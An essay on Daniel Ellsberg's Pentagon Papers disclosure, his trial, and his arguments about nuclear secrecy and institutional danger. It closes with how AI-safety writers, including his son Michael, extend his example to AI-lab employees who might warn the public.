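# Daniel Ellsberg's whistleblowing as a precedent for insiders at AI labs

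## What did Ellsberg disclose, and what came of it?

Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023) was an American military analyst who in 1971 gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of US decisions on Vietnam. He had earlier helped plan for nuclear war, which he wrote about in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). The Nixon administration prosecuted him, but the case collapsed before the jury reached a verdict. Some writers on AI safety now use his example to argue about what employees of AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, owe the public.

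Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or serious danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential material, usually to the press. Ellsberg disclosed classified information, which the government had formally restricted on the ground that disclosure would harm national security. People who disclose such material risk prison under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law that, among other things, forbids passing on national defence information with reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract not to reveal an employer's confidential information, and employers usually enforce it by suing. Ellsberg wanted a public interest defence, which is a legal right to argue before a jury that a disclosure served the public, but US law did not provide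 one.

### An insider, 1959 to 1969

Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked closely with the Pentagon, in 1959 and specialised in nuclear strategy. In August 1964 he moved to the Defense Department as special assistant to John McNaughton, the assistant secretary for international security affairs. LSU Law Center's *The Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers) Trial* puts his first full day there on 4 August. That day a Navy captain in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese patrol boats were firing on his ship. The report led Congress to authorise escalation in the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, and it became clear only much later that the report was mistaken.

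Officials also knew at the time that the United States had been running clandestine raids on North Vietnam for months, and that the administration had drafted the resolution before the supposed attack, as Kobrick recounts in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019), a history for the Federal Judicial Center. The administration still told Congress that the attack was unprovoked. Ellsberg said in 1971 that he had been sceptical of this sort of deception, and yet he "helped write some of those lies".

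Ellsberg spent about two years in Vietnam as a civilian and came home doubting that the war could succeed. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, also had doubts and ordered a history of how the United States had got into the war. According to *National Archives (NARA) Releases Pentagon Papers!* (Prados, 2011), thirty-six analysts worked on the project, including Ellsberg. They produced 43 volumes totaling about 7,000 pages, plus four volumes on diplomacy with another 800 pages. The Pentagon made fifteen copies. The study's supervisors marked it "Top Secret—Sensitive". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, "Sensitive" was not an official category, and the supervisors added it to signal that the contents could embarrass people.

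Ellsberg had written much of the study's section on the Kennedy years. In 1969, back at RAND, he became one of the very few people ever to read all of it.

### Congress first, then the press

According to Ellsberg's account in *Pentagon Papers*, he began photocopying the study in October 1969 with help from Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague. In November he started passing it to Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The choice made legal sense because prosecutors cannot charge a senator for what he says on the record in the Senate. Fulbright did not release the study, even after US forces invaded Cambodia in 1970, because he feared reprisal by the executive branch. According to an account on Diendan, Senator George McGovern was supportive at first but then worried that a release would hurt his 1972 run for president. Ellsberg also urged Henry Kissinger,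 Nixon's national security adviser, to read the study, and gave more than a thousand pages to the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank.

Ellsberg approached Neil Sheehan of the *New York Times* in March 1971, nearly a year and a half after the copying began. Short accounts, including Ellsberg's own, say he gave Sheehan the papers. UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?* gives a longer account, in which Ellsberg let Sheehan only take notes until the *Times* committed to printing original documents. Ellsberg lost control of part of the leak when Sheehan and his wife secretly copied the study while the Ellsbergs were away. According to The Intercept (2023), Sheehan lied to Ellsberg.

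The *Times* published its first article on 13 June 1971. Two days later, at the government's request, a federal judge ordered the paper to stop while the court considered the matter. The civilian federal government had never before stopped a newspaper from publishing in advance. Ellsberg, now in hiding, supplied the *Washington Post* and then other papers, nineteen in all by his count. On 28 June he gave himself up in Boston. The next day, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska put some 4,100 pages into the record of his subcommittee.

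### What the papers proved, and what he held back

The study was credible because it drew on the government's own files, from the Defense Department, the State Department and the CIA, so readers did not have to trust Ellsberg. It showed that the Johnson administration had concluded by September 1964 that it would have to bomb North Vietnam, while Johnson campaigned for election as the candidate of restraint. It also showed that in April 1965 he decided to use American ground troops for offensive action and concealed the change. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which Ellsberg helped to found decades later, points to a 1965 document that attributed 70 per cent of the American aim to avoiding "a humiliating US defeat", which was not how presidents had described the war to the public.

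More broadly, Ellsberg argued that the intelligence had been pessimistic and largely right, and that successive presidents overruled it because none of them wanted to be the one who lost Indochina to the Communists. Many critics thought instead that bad intelligence had drawn the presidents into a quagmire. Ellsberg's argument is an interpretation that goes further than the individual deceptions, which the documents establish on their face. The study also stopped in 1968, so it contained nothing on Nixon's conduct of the war. Ellsberg based his belief that Nixon was repeating the pattern on other information.

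Ellsberg kept the volumes on peace negotiations from the press to avoid disrupting the talks, according to Government Executive's *National Archives posts declassified Pentagon Papers online* (2011). A July 1971 newspaper profile puts the number of volumes at three, while Prados, who worked on getting them declassified, puts it at four. The National Archives confirms that Ellsberg and Russo did not leak that part of the study. He withheld it only from publication, however. The indictment, which Famous Trials reproduces, lists a volume on the 1967–68 negotiations among the things he took and passed to Russo.

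Whether the rest did harm is disputed. Elbridge Durbrow, a former ambassador to South Vietnam, said on television in October 1971 that foreign governments would now be less willing to speak in confidence, and that some had already protested. Kissinger privately told Nixon that the leak would weaken his hand with Hanoi. But the judges who heard the government's witnesses in New York and Washington found no proof of serious injury to national security. Prados and his colleagues later compared the government's list of dangerous secrets with the text and called the claims "exceedingly thin even in 1971". Their comparison does not settle Durbrow's point about confidence, which is harder to test than the claims about particular secrets.

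### Two court cases

The newspapers' case and Ellsberg's case were separate, and accounts that run them together make his legal position look stronger than it was.

On 30 June 1971 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. The newspapers could resume publishing, but the ruling gave Ellsberg, their source, no protection. Several justices remarked that the government might still prosecute the newspapers, and the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the Court did not rule out prosecuting Ellsberg either.

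A grand jury in Los Angeles had indicted him a few days earlier. A revised indictment at the end of December 1971 added charges and a co-defendant, Russo. Ellsberg faced twelve felony counts under the Espionage Act and a statute on the theft of government property, with a possible 115 years in prison. The theft counts, which do not mention the *Times*, concern his taking and keeping volumes in Los Angeles County in 1969 and 1970 and passing them to Russo and a woman named Linda Sinay.

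Ellsberg has called criminal charges for a leak to the American public unprecedented. That is a slight overstatement, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Press-related prosecutions under the Espionage Act* includes the 1957 court-martial of a man named Nickerson.

The trial opened in January 1973 before Judge Matthew Byrne. Ellsberg tried to argue that officials had classified the study to keep it from Americans and not from an enemy. Byrne ruled the argument irrelevant, and so the jury never heard Ellsberg's main reason for doing what he did. From late April, however, the government began to disclose what it had been doing to him:

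- A White House unit known as the Plumbers, which Nixon had approved to stop leaks, had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist in September 1971 to look for his records. The CIA had supplied disguises and cameras.
- The FBI had recorded Ellsberg's conversations on a wiretap, and the government could not find the tapes, the logs or the authorisations.
- John Ehrlichman, a senior Nixon aide, had sounded out Byrne during the trial about becoming director of the FBI.

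Byrne dismissed the charges on 11 May 1973, the 89th day of the trial, and barred the government from retrying them. Some popular accounts call this a mistrial, but it should be called a dismissal, because a mistrial on its own generally leaves prosecutors free to start again before a new jury. *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Ellsberg as "freed on a mistrial", and POV and the Knight First Amendment Institute also use that word. The confusion goes back to the judge, whom Time's *Pentagon Papers* quotes as announcing that he would "declare a mistrial and grant the motion to dismiss". In the text of the ruling that Famous Trials prints, Byrne said that "a mistrial alone would not be fair" and that the defendants should not run the risk of a second trial.

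The defence had asked for an acquittal, but Byrne dismissed the case instead, and Ellsberg called the result a partial victory. Byrne said that the charges raised serious issues which he would have preferred to see argued to the end, but that the government's conduct had made a fair verdict impossible. He therefore did not decide whether an official may leak classified documents in the public interest. In the 1980s, courts ruled against the leaker on related questions in the prosecution of a Navy intelligence analyst named Morison. The trial judge excluded evidence of Morison's patriotism as irrelevant under the Espionage Act, and an appeals court held that the Act covers people who give information to the press. Ellsberg's freedom is not evidence for other insiders that the law tolerates such disclosures.

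### Did he end the war?

Wiblin and Harris write that the Pentagon Papers "helped end the Vietnam War and Nixon presidency". The first claim is about how the papers affected opinion and the second is about how Nixon responded, and the evidence for them is quite different.

The disclosure had a limited effect on public opinion. By 1970, a year before publication, polls showed that most Americans thought military involvement in Vietnam had been a mistake. The historian George Herring, in a retrospective that Portside reposted, says the papers strengthened opposition to the war although few people read them. Nieman Lab likewise credits Ellsberg with accelerating a shift that was under way. The war went on for almost four more years, until 30 April 1975. The papers also damaged trust in government in general. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told him the day after publication that ordinary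 people would not understand much of the detail but would learn that a president can be wrong.

Nixon's reaction had larger consequences. At first he hardly cared, since the study ended before his election and embarrassed his predecessors. Miller Center's *The Pentagon Papers*, which draws on the White House tapes, argues that he feared further leaks of his own secrets, especially his effort to keep South Vietnam away from peace talks before the 1968 election and his secret bombing of Cambodia. He suspected three former Defense Department officials of a conspiracy, and on 14 June he remarked that he had never heard Ellsberg's name. Ellsberg gives himself a larger role. He says Nixon learned that Ellsberg had also copied a secret study from Nixon's own National Security Council, and concluded that he might have more. Both accounts could be true, since Nixon could have come to suspect Ellsberg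 after the others, but the tapes suggest that Nixon feared further leaks before he suspected Ellsberg.

The next links are well documented. Nixon approved the Plumbers in the week after publication. Two of the men behind the burglary of the psychiatrist's office, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, went on to plan the Watergate break-in of June 1972, and the cover-up of that crime forced Nixon to resign in August 1974. The link between Watergate and the end of the war is more speculative. Ellsberg holds that the scandal gave Congress the confidence to cut off money for combat in 1973. In a recorded interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said that the war would not have ended without Watergate, and that Watergate would not have taken the turn it did without the anti-war movement. He may be right, but the United States had signed a peace agreement in January 1973, before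 most of these revelations, and we cannot know whether the war would have continued without the scandal.

It is therefore defensible to say that Ellsberg helped end the war, provided one adds that most of the help came from crimes he neither foresaw nor could have relied on. He told *Reason* magazine in 1973 that all he could hope to do himself was make the documents available, and that reading them and acting on them was up to other people.

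### What he disclosed late, or never

Almost seven years passed between Ellsberg's first day at the Pentagon and the first article in the *Times*. In 1971 he said of the official lies he had known about, "I did not expose them", and a profile from that year says he thought of himself as a war criminal. He was speaking of the deception as a whole, not the Tonkin Gulf in particular. Still, the timing explains why the delay weighed on him. When he started in 1964, Congress had not yet authorised the escalation, and by 1971 most of the public had already turned against it.

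While copying the Vietnam study, Ellsberg also copied a large amount of material on planning for nuclear war. He again waited, intending to release this material later. Savage (2021), in *New Leak by Daniel Ellsberg*, reports that most of it was lost. Ellsberg's public case against the nuclear system was delayed for decades, until his book.

One document survived, a Top Secret study of the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis that his friend Morton Halperin had written for RAND in 1966. According to The San Juan Daily Star, Ellsberg had not given it to reporters in 1971 because it dealt with a different subject. He explains in his note on the page *Daniel Ellsberg Makes New Unauthorized Disclosure* that Halperin had found that American leaders, especially military commanders, very seriously considered using nuclear weapons against China. Much of this was blacked out in RAND's public version. Ellsberg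 put the full text online in 2017, the BBC reports, but hardly anyone noticed until he called Savage, a *New York Times* reporter, in the spring of 2021.

He was ninety by then and told Savage that he wanted the government to prosecute him. A trial would have let him challenge the use of the Espionage Act against people who inform the public, and the rule that had stopped him from explaining himself to a jury in 1973. He died in June 2023 without getting that trial.

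## Why did Ellsberg think institutions keep dangerous secrets, and what did he tell insiders to do?

Ellsberg thought that normal people in normal organisations can prepare for a catastrophe that none of them intends. The title of his interview with Wiblin and Harris calls this institutional insanity. He knew many of the people planning for nuclear war, including Air Force colonels he drank beer with in the evenings. He liked most of them, and it frightened him that they were not evil.

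Ellsberg made his argument in *The Doomsday Machine*, drawing on his years at RAND and the Pentagon. Undark reports that he had lost most of the nuclear documents he copied, so he relied on memory, notes and files that the government had since declassified. Some of the details below therefore depend on his account.

### The expected death toll

In the spring of 1961 Ellsberg drafted a question about how many people in the Soviet Union and China would die if the United States carried out its plan for general nuclear war. The White House was to send it, in President Kennedy's name, to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Ellsberg did not expect a proper answer, because officers he worked with on the Air Force planning staff were convinced that nobody had calculated the toll. He hoped the Chiefs' embarrassment would help the secretary of defense change the plan.

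The Chiefs answered promptly. According to Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*, they estimated about 275 million deaths at once and about 50 million more over the next six months. When he asked about the rest of the world, the total rose to roughly 600 million. *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (Ellsberg, 2009), an early instalment of his nuclear memoir, breaks down the additional deaths: about 100 million in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries near the target area, such as Finland and India. American weapons alone would have caused these deaths. The Chiefs left out Soviet retaliation, which Ellsberg had not asked about, and their planners left out fire because they found its effects harder to predict than those of blast or fallout.

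The Joint Chiefs knew the plan's expected death toll, but the public and even some of the officers who worked on the plan did not. Ellsberg had assumed the military had built a doomsday machine by accident. "I was working for people who were crazier than I had thought", he says in a profile on Bunk.

The plan stayed in place partly because of money. President Eisenhower reportedly found it appalling in private, but he approved it and insisted, largely for budgetary reasons, on having no other plan for fighting the Soviet Union. The target list was essentially the same however a war began, so American forces would have destroyed Chinese cities even if China had no part in the conflict. Presidents also feared looking weak. Ellsberg told Wiblin that none of them wanted to launch the weapons, but all of them wanted to be able to threaten to, in some cases mainly to avoid being accused of appeasement.

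Ellsberg thought nuclear threats had some use. He believed that West Berlin stayed out of Soviet hands only because the United States might have started a nuclear war over it, and he favoured keeping a small nuclear force as long as other countries had one. He objected to the threats because they created a constant risk of killing most people on Earth.

That last claim depends on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and destroy harvests worldwide. Ellsberg said a few hundred weapons used on cities would cut sunlight by about 70 per cent and starve about 99 per cent of humanity. The calculations date from the early 1980s, so nobody could have given them to Kennedy.

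Researchers disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Wiblin told Ellsberg that some well-informed people doubted that enough smoke would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere. Ellsberg replied that he was not a scientist, but granted that this was the main uncertainty. A study from Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, had recently challenged earlier research predicting that one to two billion people would starve after a war between India and Pakistan. Ellsberg objected that the study used a classified model that outsiders could not check, and that it did not cover a war between the United States and Russia.

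The Joint Chiefs' estimate of 600 million deaths does not depend on the dispute over smoke and nuclear winter. But Ellsberg also believed that a president under attack would gain nothing by retaliating and that the attacker would starve anyway. Those claims are much weaker if nuclear winter would be mild.

### Secret authority to launch

By 1958 Eisenhower had secretly authorised regional commanders to use nuclear weapons if he was incapacitated or if they lost contact with Washington, though most Americans believed that only the president could order a nuclear strike. Admiral Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, passed the authority further down on similar terms. At the time, communications between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day on average, as did those between Hawaii and the western Pacific.

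Ellsberg found this out by questioning commanders on field trips, and he described it publicly before he published *The Doomsday Machine*. A 1977 newspaper report, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, says he told a news conference about a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had twelve planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and who "felt he could order these planes into action". The major may have been wrong about his authority, but he could still have started a war by acting on that belief.

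In January 1961 Ellsberg briefed McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. According to UMass Amherst, Kennedy had not known about the arrangement and decided to continue it.

Delegating launch authority was meant to deter an attack on Washington. An enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by destroying the capital, and would lose that hope only if it knew that commanders elsewhere could still fire. But every additional officer who could launch added to the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch, whether or not the enemy knew about the delegation. By keeping it secret, the United States took on the whole risk and gave up most of the benefit. Officials made things worse by insisting in public that only the president could give the order, since an enemy who believed them had more reason to strike Washington first.

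The Soviet Union made the same mistake when it kept Dead Hand secret. Dead Hand was a system designed to launch the country's remaining missiles if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the country's leaders. Ellsberg saw a similar error in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hid the nuclear warheads he had in Cuba, although in Ellsberg's view he could have ruled out an American invasion by showing one or two of them.

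Ellsberg thought officials hid the delegation because it looked dangerous, and he attributed Khrushchev's silence to bureaucratic habit. Neither explanation has much to do with strategy. The argument has a limit, because a cautious enemy may guess that a secret deterrent exists and be deterred to some degree. Ellsberg himself said that "of course" the Russians would have arranged to retaliate after losing Moscow.

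### The missile gap

The missile gap was the false belief, held in the United States from about 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Kennedy campaigned on it for the Senate in 1958 and again for president, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND believed it too, and it was the reason for much of their work. They thought a Soviet surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground.

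In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg says that in August 1961 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 missiles, the State Department estimated about 160, and Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, believed there were 1,000. In September new satellite coverage showed four, while the United States had about forty.

Sources don't all agree with Ellsberg on the estimate's size and date. The American Prospect (1994) also reports a late-1961 estimate of four, but Weapons and Warfare puts the September estimate at between 10 and 25. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, dates the new figure to June. A later official estimate published by the U.S. State Department supports Ellsberg's number, putting the first generation of Soviet missiles at only four launchers at one site. The United States was ahead on any of these figures.

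The satellite programme was classified above Top Secret, and only a handful of people at RAND had access to it. Ellsberg did not have the clearance, but someone at the Pentagon told him anyway, which he calls almost unprecedented. He could not tell RAND because he and his colleagues would all have lost their access. Analysts working seventy-hour weeks on the missile gap therefore continued without the one fact that would have disproved their premise.

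The armed services competed for the same money. A large Soviet force would justify a large Air Force budget, and the Air Force paid for most of RAND's work. The Army and Navy estimated that the Soviets had only "a few" missiles. Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues thought they were deliberately underestimating the number, almost treasonably, to hold down the Air Force's share. The Army and Navy turned out to be right. But each side's estimate favored its own budget, so an outsider could not have found the truth by asking who stood to gain.

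It is also unclear how much the Air Force was lying. Ellsberg told Wiblin that its highest levels understood that the Soviets had almost no missiles, but he also said, at nearly the same point in the conversation, that Power believed they had a thousand.

The correction changed little. According to Ellsberg, an interagency group asked whether American forces were still adequate given the new figures and concluded that they were, but no one asked whether the planned force was too large. McNamara, as secretary of defense, said he could not really justify more than about 400 new missiles, but he settled on 1,000 because he feared impeachment if he went lower.

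### Profits

By 2018 Ellsberg put more weight on the role of weapons manufacturers. He told Wiblin that the Cold War had been "a marketing campaign for selling war planes", because companies such as Boeing and Lockheed faced bankruptcy after 1945 without military orders and needed an enemy large enough to justify those orders. When Wiblin asked how confident he was, Ellsberg said the idea was "relatively new for me, frankly", and far too little researched. He had taken much of it from books he read after finishing *The Doomsday Machine*. But that book already contained part of the idea. Paul Jay, who interviewed Ellsberg at length, reads out closing recommendations from it that call for giving up the profits and jobs tied to first-strike weapons.

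Profit can explain why a weapons programme is hard to cancel, but it is a poor explanation for the arms race as a whole. The Soviet Union built its own doomsday machine in the 1960s without private contractors, which Ellsberg attributed to a desire to match the United States. His evidence about service budgets and political fear is better than his evidence about profit, because he worked with the people involved but had no inside view of the companies.

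### The Trinity test

In July 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded the first one in New Mexico. Some of them had worried that the heat might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, which would have killed everything on Earth. Their calculations showed that this was extremely unlikely.

Ellsberg argued that such a calculation is only as good as the physics behind it. If the calculated chance of disaster is p, the chance that the scientists have missed something important is m, and the chance of disaster if they have is q, then the overall risk is (1 − m)p + mq. When p is tiny, nearly all the risk can come from mq, which the calculation does not cover. Nine years later, in the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb, scientists assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not add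 to the explosion. It did, and the yield was about 15 megatons, three times what they had thought possible. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat about a hundred miles away, and one of its crew died.

The scientists at Trinity knew they were taking a risk, and Ellsberg found no evidence that anyone told President Truman. Incentives explain less here than in Ellsberg's other cases, because he names no budget or profit behind the decision. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

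Ellsberg also said that the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 10 per cent. That figure is doubtful. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes it only to "one account". By Ellsberg's own telling, Fermi was offering odds on whether the bomb would incinerate New Mexico, which sounds more like gallows humour than a considered estimate. *Set the Atmosphere on Fire*, a personal web page, calls it a joke, but this is weak evidence. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist on the project, says in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that it never occurred to him that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

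The other well-known number comes from a 1959 magazine article about Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Citing that article, Scientific American reports that Compton calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million, while Nautilus reports that he would go ahead only if the risk was below three in a million.

Ellsberg's argument does not depend on Fermi. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. Even if Bethe was right that there was no real danger, a small group had relied on its own confidence in a matter that concerned everyone.

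### The warning to Kissinger

Ellsberg also thought that secrecy damages the judgement of people who are given access to secrets. He advised Henry Kissinger about this in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter government and receive clearances above Top Secret. Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets* includes his reconstruction of what he said, and Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the passage.

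Ellsberg told Kissinger that getting secret information would first exhilarate him, and then make him feel like a fool for having written about the same subjects without it. After about two weeks, he would instead think that everyone without the information was a fool. He would need two or three years to learn that the secret material was often wrong too. In the meantime he would listen to outsiders while wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew, find this exhausting, and stop listening. He would also have to lie to them about what he knew, and so would come to treat them as people to manipulate. Ellsberg said Kissinger would become "incapable of learning from most people in the world".

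Ellsberg's warning rests on one man's observation of his superiors, his colleagues and himself. The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?*, a largely admiring review of the memoir, questions how well he understood his relations with others. The missile gap both supports and complicates Ellsberg's warning. RAND's analysts looked down on Eisenhower, who doubted the gap, because they trusted their classified estimates. But Ellsberg was finally corrected by a still more secret estimate, which no outsider could have given him.

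### What he told insiders to do

Ellsberg told Wiblin that people who sign a nondisclosure agreement should privately resolve to honour it only so long as keeping the secret "does not unjustly condemn others to death" and does not conceal criminal or unconstitutional behaviour. He added that secrecy should not protect "enormously reckless, dangerous behavior" either. This last category is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about what is reckless, but his nuclear cases mostly depend on it, since presidents had approved both the war plan and the delegation.

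He also had an argument for government employees. Whistleblower Network News' *Daniel Ellsberg On Whistleblowing* (2018) reports that he said he had signed many nondisclosure agreements but taken only one oath, to defend the Constitution.

Ellsberg would not advise anyone to join an organisation in order to leak. He found it hard to say that this would be wrong, but it amounted to spying and meant lying about one's intentions from the start. Someone who makes a promise of secrecy with a private reservation is arguably concealing something too, but may well keep that promise for a whole career, which an infiltrator never intends to do.

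Ellsberg thought that working outside the executive branch was often a better way to reduce the nuclear danger. Insiders learn more, but they risk adopting the institution's values, and other interests override their recommendations. He credited outside pressure, much of it from scientists, with the nuclear test ban treaties and with preventing perhaps a trillion dollars of spending on missile defence. Within government, he favoured Congress, where staff could help revive its power to investigate. He thought those who do join the executive branch should be ready to give up their careers.

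In 2018 Ellsberg told an audience "don't do what I did", meaning that they should not wait until the bombs were falling. But he also recommended staying in a job long enough to collect sufficient evidence. The two pieces of advice can conflict, and he gave no rule for deciding when to act. He admitted that the chance of changing policy was slim, but thought it worth the personal risk if the stakes were high enough.

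He applied the same rule to companies. Companies can sue but not prosecute, and Ellsberg thought the threat of a lawsuit was "more than enough" to keep most people quiet. His example was Merrell Williams and Jeffrey Wigand, who broke their nondisclosure agreements and revealed that tobacco executives knew their product was addictive and caused cancer, although the executives had sworn otherwise to Congress. Ellsberg said the two men did "just what I did" and may have saved countless lives, but he conceded that the industry had made up its lost profits by selling more abroad. He wanted legislation to limit nondisclosure agreements where they conceal crimes.

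### Are harmful disclosures hard to find?

Ellsberg accepted that someone who discloses secrets may be wrong and may put people in danger. He said of himself, "I could've been wrong." But he argued that it was very hard to find a case in which someone took such a personal risk and made things more dangerous. Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning leaked large amounts of classified material in the 2010s. Ellsberg pointed out that the US government had accused them of having blood on their hands but had not named one person who was physically harmed.

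That is some evidence, because the government had every reason to produce an example. But the test is narrow, because officials may be unable to identify a victim without exposing another secret, and disclosures can do harm other than physical injury to a named person. After the Pentagon Papers, for example, a former ambassador feared that foreign governments would stop speaking frankly, which would be a harm without an identifiable victim.

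Two awkward cases fall just outside Ellsberg's category of whistleblowers. *Are you really in a race?* credits espionage from the Manhattan Project with letting the Soviet Union build a bomb within four years of the war. Spies take personal risks too, but Ellsberg was talking about people who inform the public. The same essay describes an official disclosure that may have backfired. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that Ellsberg had influenced, meant to show Moscow that Washington knew there was no missile gap. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany, so the speech looked like a deliberate humiliation. It may have persuaded Soviet leaders that Kennedy was a reckless militarist, and so contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Because the speech had official approval, it does not refute Ellsberg's claim about whistleblowers,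 but it suggests that telling the truth about weapons at a bad time can be dangerous.

Ellsberg was more careful in practice than his claim suggests. In 1971 he withheld the volumes on peace negotiations from the press, and in 2018 he told his audience that disclosing some secrets can only do harm, and that each whistleblower has to judge which ones.

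## How do writers on AI safety use his example?

Ellsberg said little about AI. In his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he listed it as a threat alongside nuclear weapons, climate change, genetic engineering and biological warfare, but made no argument about AI itself. He said it would be crazy to feel confident that humans will survive all of these threats.

In 2023, the year Ellsberg died, his youngest son Michael, a copywriter, talked with him about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity. Michael describes the conversation to Liron Shapira in *Facing AI Doom, Lessons from Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers)*, an episode of a podcast about that danger. Daniel was agnostic and said, "This isn't my field." He tried a GPT model, which did not impress him much. Michael thinks he could persuade his father if Daniel were alive now. He may be right, but anyone who applies Ellsberg's ideas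 to AI is extending them without his endorsement.

### The duty to disclose

Michael argues that employees of an AI lab owe the public a warning if internal estimates show that the danger is much greater than their leaders admit. He reasons that they have a duty to the public as well as to their chief executive, because a decision that could kill everyone is not the company's alone to make. Michael says he knows his father would have agreed with this much, and that is plausible. In *Nuclear Risks*, a Foresight Institute discussion held when he was ninety, Ellsberg said the First Amendment had not protected Americans from the atomic bomb or the Vietnam War, because "Everybody kept their mouths shut."

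Michael's main example is the Tonkin Gulf. He says everyone in the Pentagon knew within days that the reported attack was essentially a radar mistake, and that they should have told the families whose children would be sent to fight. In fact, officials knew at the time that the administration was hiding its own raids, but they did not know that the report was mistaken. An AI lab employee is likely to be in a similar position, knowing that leaders have left out something important but unable to prove that the official account is false.

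Michael also makes a stronger demand, which he describes as "getting more into my own views". He says that, whether or not a lab is hiding anything, anyone there who believes the technology has even a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity should "just stop", take a pay cut somewhere else and say publicly why. He accepts that the company would fill the job, so resigning would not slow the work, but he thinks what the person says afterwards makes it worthwhile. Michael puts the probability of doom at 99 per cent and thinks only an international treaty could prevent it. He thinks a treaty needs a change in public opinion, which insiders are best placed to bring about because people believe someone who has given up millions of dollars to speak.

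Michael can find some support for the stronger demand in his father's life. In 2026 he and Jan Thomas, Ellsberg's longtime assistant, published *Truth and Consequence*, a collection from fifty years of Ellsberg's notebooks. In Current Affairs' *What We Must Learn From "the Most Dangerous Man in America"*, an interview about the book, Michael describes a car accident when Daniel was fifteen. Daniel's mother insisted that the family drive through the night. Daniel's father objected that he was too tired, but he gave in and fell asleep at the wheel. The crash killed Daniel's mother and sister. Daniel came to see his father as a subordinate who knew a plan was dangerous, said so, and then obeyed when he could have refused to drive.

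The notebooks also come close to describing a company. In a note from 1984, Ellsberg wrote that leaders see themselves as answerable to "stockholders, the organization, or voters" in a way that "leaves them no choice", and that this protects them from their own consciences. Michael sums up his father's view by calling organisations "responsibility-deflecting machines". But nobody in the interview mentions AI.

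### Are the estimates hidden?

Michael's first argument depends on a gap between what labs believe and what they say, but that gap has largely closed on the main risk, that AI could endanger humanity. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that lab leaders are giving this warning themselves. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over the same fear in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He posted that estimate on X, so a whistleblower could not reveal it as a secret. Fortune (2026) adds that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

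Labs may still be hiding more specific things. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relays Axios reporting from November 2026 that staff at both companies worry the newest unreleased models may be too capable for anyone to use safely, and complain that managers care more about winning the race. Outsiders cannot judge a model they have never seen, whatever its makers say about AI in general, so Michael's first argument is strongest for facts about particular systems and weak for overall probabilities of doom. His second argument is unaffected because it never relied on secrets.

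Coxon seems to be a good example of Ellsberg's claim that sacrifice makes insiders credible. He left two months before his equity would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Fortune reports that his resignation post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. But Axios reported the lost equity only after the post had gone viral, so the sacrifice probably explains little of the difference. Fortune points instead to a public that had become more willing to listen.

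*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), by contrast, suggests that paying whistleblowers would make a programme for reporting breaches of AI rules work better, as would protecting them and letting them report anonymously. Its cases date from 1978 to 2020, too late to include Ellsberg. The two views are compatible because a government office can investigate a tip, so what the informant stands to gain matters less. The public usually cannot check an insider's claim and has to judge it partly by what the insider gave up to make it.

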